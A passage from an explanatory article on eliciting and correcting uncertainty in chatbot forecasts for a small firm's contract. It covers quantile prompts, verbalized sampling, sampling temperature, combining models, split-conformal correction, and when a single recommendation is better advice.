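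Experiments on communication between people give advisers a reason to admit doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedge holds up better. It is less clear whether the same is true of chatbots, because a user who acts on one forecast may never learn that its range was too narrow.

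### Asking for quantiles and failure cases

During training, developers could address the lack of variety with methods such as Soft Preference Learning or calibration fine-tuning. Someone using a finished chatbot can only change the request or adjust the reply.

The simplest change is to ask for numbers. Words are a poor way to convey a spread. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. The firm could proceed as follows:

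1. Ask for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the contract's result.
2. Ask what could make the result much worse, how likely each cause is, and what the firm would then receive.
3. Compare the two replies, and ask for new percentiles if they conflict.

Suppose the model puts the 5th percentile at $67,000, then gives a 15% chance that the main customer withdraws, leaving the firm with less than $50,000. These estimates contradict each other, because a 15% chance of less than $50,000 means the 5th percentile must be below $50,000.

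The comparison is necessary because a model can mention a possibility that its numbers ignore, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Brazilian inflation.

Asking a model for a whole distribution in one reply usually works better than repeating a question, but a model that does well with one method may be mediocre with the other. Across nine tasks in *BehaviorBench*, the models' rankings under the two methods correlated at only 0.51.

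Consistent numbers can still be wrong, and they can change with how a user sets up the conversation. When Ulmer and colleagues had commercial models answer the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator, the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy far better in some roles than in others. A neutral request is safer than one that tells the model to act as a confident consultant.

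### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is a more structured version of the same idea. They ask a model to sample five responses from the full distribution and give the probability of each. In a variant, they ask for responses from the tails, each with a probability below 0.10.

They attribute this to a tuned model giving the most typical reply to any request. A request for one joke therefore gets a familiar joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities gets a varied set, which can approximate the distribution the model learned in pretraining. The method works around the loss of variety without removing it.

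In an experiment with the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, changing the prompt recovered much of the variety that seemed to disappear during preference tuning. The base model's diversity score on a poem-writing task was 45.4%. With an ordinary request, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and then to 10.8% after direct preference optimization, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30%, or two thirds of the base model's score.

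Someone making a decision needs accurate probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name US states, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten replies, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The probabilities recovered the pretraining distribution well, but how often people write about an event can differ from how often it happens. If successful cafés attract more articles than failed ones, probabilities that perfectly matched the text would make success look too likely.

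In another of their tests, models played people whom someone was trying to persuade to give to a charity, and the researchers compared the simulated donations with those real people had made in the same situation. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one, especially for larger models and reasoning models. This is encouraging for predicting how customers might respond, though it doesn't test the probabilities in a forecast.

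Later comparisons have been less favourable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage of simple questions was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities added. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) broadened three models' answers to a symbolic task by randomizing how the problem was presented, which outperformed verbalized sampling by 23 to 25 percentage points. A user can try something similar by listing the facts of a case in a different order in each new conversation.

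The stated probabilities also need checking. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that models' confidences often add up to more than 100%, even when the models list several answers together. In the tail version, the five results each have a probability below 0.10, so together they account for less than half of the total. Someone who treated them as the full set of possibilities would greatly overestimate the chance of extreme results. They are useful as prompts for contingency plans, but the firm shouldn't calculate a standard deviation from them.

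### Why a higher temperature doesn't supply the missing outcomes

Raising the sampling temperature makes answers more varied, but it applies the same rule to every token, whether or not the token makes sense. At temperature T, a token with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T).

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95% to its top answer, 1% to each of four other sensible answers, and the last 1% to 10,000 nonsensical tokens combined.

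| Temperature | Favourite answer | Other sensible answers | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 9% | 46% |
| 2 | 9% | 4% | 88% |

When the most likely token loses probability, most of it goes to nonsensical tokens because there are so many of them, though each remains very unlikely. The sensible alternatives never reach 10%.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 14 models. The researchers asked for random digits or a random US state so that they could calculate the probability of every valid answer. Higher temperatures made the valid answers more varied but moved even more probability to invalid ones. The trade-off became worse as answers got longer, because each additional token is another chance for an error.

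Many chatbots discard unlikely tokens before they sample, which removes some of the nonsense. This works only if the valid tokens rank above the invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a filter given the number of valid tokens at each step but not their identities. It solved the problem for US states but not for random digits. In story writing, valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so every cutoff either admitted bad continuations or excluded good ones.

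Even if every answer were sensible, changing the temperature couldn't correct a mistaken ranking. A temperature of T changes the odds between two answers from p₁/p₂ to (p₁/p₂)^(1/T), so the more likely answer stays more likely. If a model wrongly assigns a higher probability to a large gain than to a small loss, it will do so at every temperature. In an experiment with the OLMo model, *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that a temperature of about 1.9 matched the entropy of the training text but not its distribution.

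Baldelli and colleagues also compared their calibration fine-tuning with changing the temperature. No single temperature made the original models produce both answers as valid and distributions as accurate as those of the fine-tuned versions. Even when the researchers chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, which a user could not do, only the smallest original model beat both of its fine-tuned versions.

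A high temperature is even less useful for a stated range. It might change a digit and turn a lower limit of $67,000 into $87,000 or $47,000, but that variation reflects the probabilities of digits, not new information about the contract.

### Combining different models

Disagreement among several models can give the user a better reason to widen a range, because it is a sign of uncertainty. But the resulting range depends on how the user combines the forecasts.

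Suppose three models' forecasts have means of $80,000, $100,000 and $120,000, each with a standard deviation of $20,000. Averaging the lower ends of their ranges, and then the upper ends, gives a combined range as wide as each original, which leaves out the disagreement between the forecasts. The alternative is to treat each forecast as equally likely to be right. By the law of total variance, the combined variance is then the average variance plus the variance of the means. With amounts in thousands of dollars, that is 400 + 267 = 667, which gives a standard deviation of about $25,800.

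If all three models had given a mean of $100,000, combining them would have left the standard deviation at $20,000. The firm would then have to decide how much weight to give their agreement. Because models from different developers tend to make the same errors, ten of them may provide only about as much information as two independent forecasters. Agreement among models is therefore a poor reason to narrow a range, although disagreement is still a good reason to widen one.

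The forecasters in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* seem to have been cautious about relying more on AI when a second one gave them advice. The weights on the two AIs' recommendations added up to 0.65, the same as the weight on the company's AI alone, though the second AI did change which advice they followed.

### Correcting ranges with past errors

Unlike the methods so far, split-conformal prediction can guarantee a particular coverage, under one condition. It does this by measuring how far a model's earlier ranges missed and widening new ranges to match. Epstein and colleagues describe the version below. Suppose the firm has records of 19 completed contracts.

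1. Ask the model for a 90% range for each contract, giving it only what the firm knew at the start.
2. Score each range by how far the result fell outside it. If the range runs from L to U and the result is y, the score is the larger of L − y and y − U. A range of $60,000 to $110,000 scores $15,000 if the result was $45,000, and −$10,000 if it was $100,000.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 contracts, k is 18, so this is the second-largest score.
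4. Subtract that score from the lower end of every new range and add it to the upper end.

If the score is $14,000, the new contract's range widens from $67,000 to $133,000 out to $53,000 to $147,000. The lower end is then $47,000 below the mean, the same as the reserve calculated earlier.

The method works because, if the new contract is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. In 18 of those places it is no larger than the score used for the correction, so the new range contains the result with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This is true however badly calibrated the model is and whether or not the results follow a bell curve. If the original ranges were too wide, the correction is negative and narrows them.

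In FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues calculated the correction on 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. The corrected ranges came close to their target coverage at every level. The interval score, for which lower is better, fell by an average of 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges. The extra width of the corrected ranges raised the score, but by much less than the drop in penalties for missing the true answer lowered it.

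A small business may have too few records for the method, which needs at least 9 past cases for a 90% range, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. The guaranteed 90% coverage is also an average over all the sets of past cases the firm might have had. With 19 cases, the true coverage of the corrected ranges typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points, and with 500 cases by about one.

Adding the same $14,000 to every range also makes little sense if some contracts are worth $5,000 and others $5 million. The firm can measure the misses as percentages instead. Even then, ranges that cover 90% of outcomes overall might cover 97% for routine contracts and only 60% for unusual ones. A firm that wants a reserve should score only misses on the low side, because the ordinary method could reach 90% coverage with every miss on that side.

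The ranking argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It fails if the future differs from the past. Suppose the 19 contracts date from calm years, and a recession then raises the true standard deviation from $28,600 to $40,000. The corrected range would then contain the result 76% of the time, only slightly more often than the original range did before the recession.

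Exchangeability can also fail when the economy stays the same. The firm may have kept records only of contracts that it completed, which leaves out the worst failures. The developer may have replaced the model, so the old errors came from a different one. Or the model's training data may have included the results of the old contracts, which would make its ranges for them look better than its real forecasts. New results are the best check. If three of the next five fall outside their 90% ranges, the firm should stop relying on the correction, since calibrated ranges would miss three or more of five results less than 1% of the time.

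### The case for a single recommendation

Someone who asks for advice usually has to choose one action, and a wide range of outcomes doesn't always make that choice difficult. Suppose a buyer offers the firm $40,000 for its contract. With the true standard deviation of $28,600, the contract will bring in more than $40,000 about 98% of the time. A reply that just tells the firm to refuse the offer is good advice, and a page of scenarios would only make that advice harder to find.

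Long lists have other drawbacks. Each added possibility takes time to consider, and a list without probabilities can give an unlikely danger as much space as a likely one. More alternatives can also come with less strategic focus, as they did for some students in the MBA trial. A business owner who keeps asking for more scenarios may miss the chance to act.

A definite recommendation can be right even when the result is close to a coin toss. If the buyer offers $94,000 and the firm cares only about the average result, it should keep the contract, which is worth $6,000 more on average. Yet there is a 42% chance that it will bring in less than $94,000. "Keep the contract" is sound advice for this firm, but "you will make more by keeping the contract" is falsely certain. Preference tuning would do no harm by itself if it made models more willing to give such advice, but it would if it encouraged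 them to promise the better result.

An adviser can be decisive and still convey the spread of outcomes in a sentence or two: "Keep the contract. It has about a one in twenty chance of bringing in less than $53,000, so make sure you can cover a shortfall of $47,000." This is only slightly longer than the recommendation alone, and it includes the figure that could change the decision.

That figure matters because the best recommendation depends on who receives it. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people act differently on the same hedged reply because their tolerance for risk differs, and they suggest adapting how a model communicates uncertainty to the user and the problem. The best recommendation also depends on finances. If a shortfall above $33,000 would bankrupt a firm, keeping the contract gives it a one in eight chance of bankruptcy. Selling the contract for $94,000 leaves a certain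 shortfall of $6,000, which the firm can afford. If the prompt doesn't state how much money the firm has, a question about that should come before any recommendation from the model.
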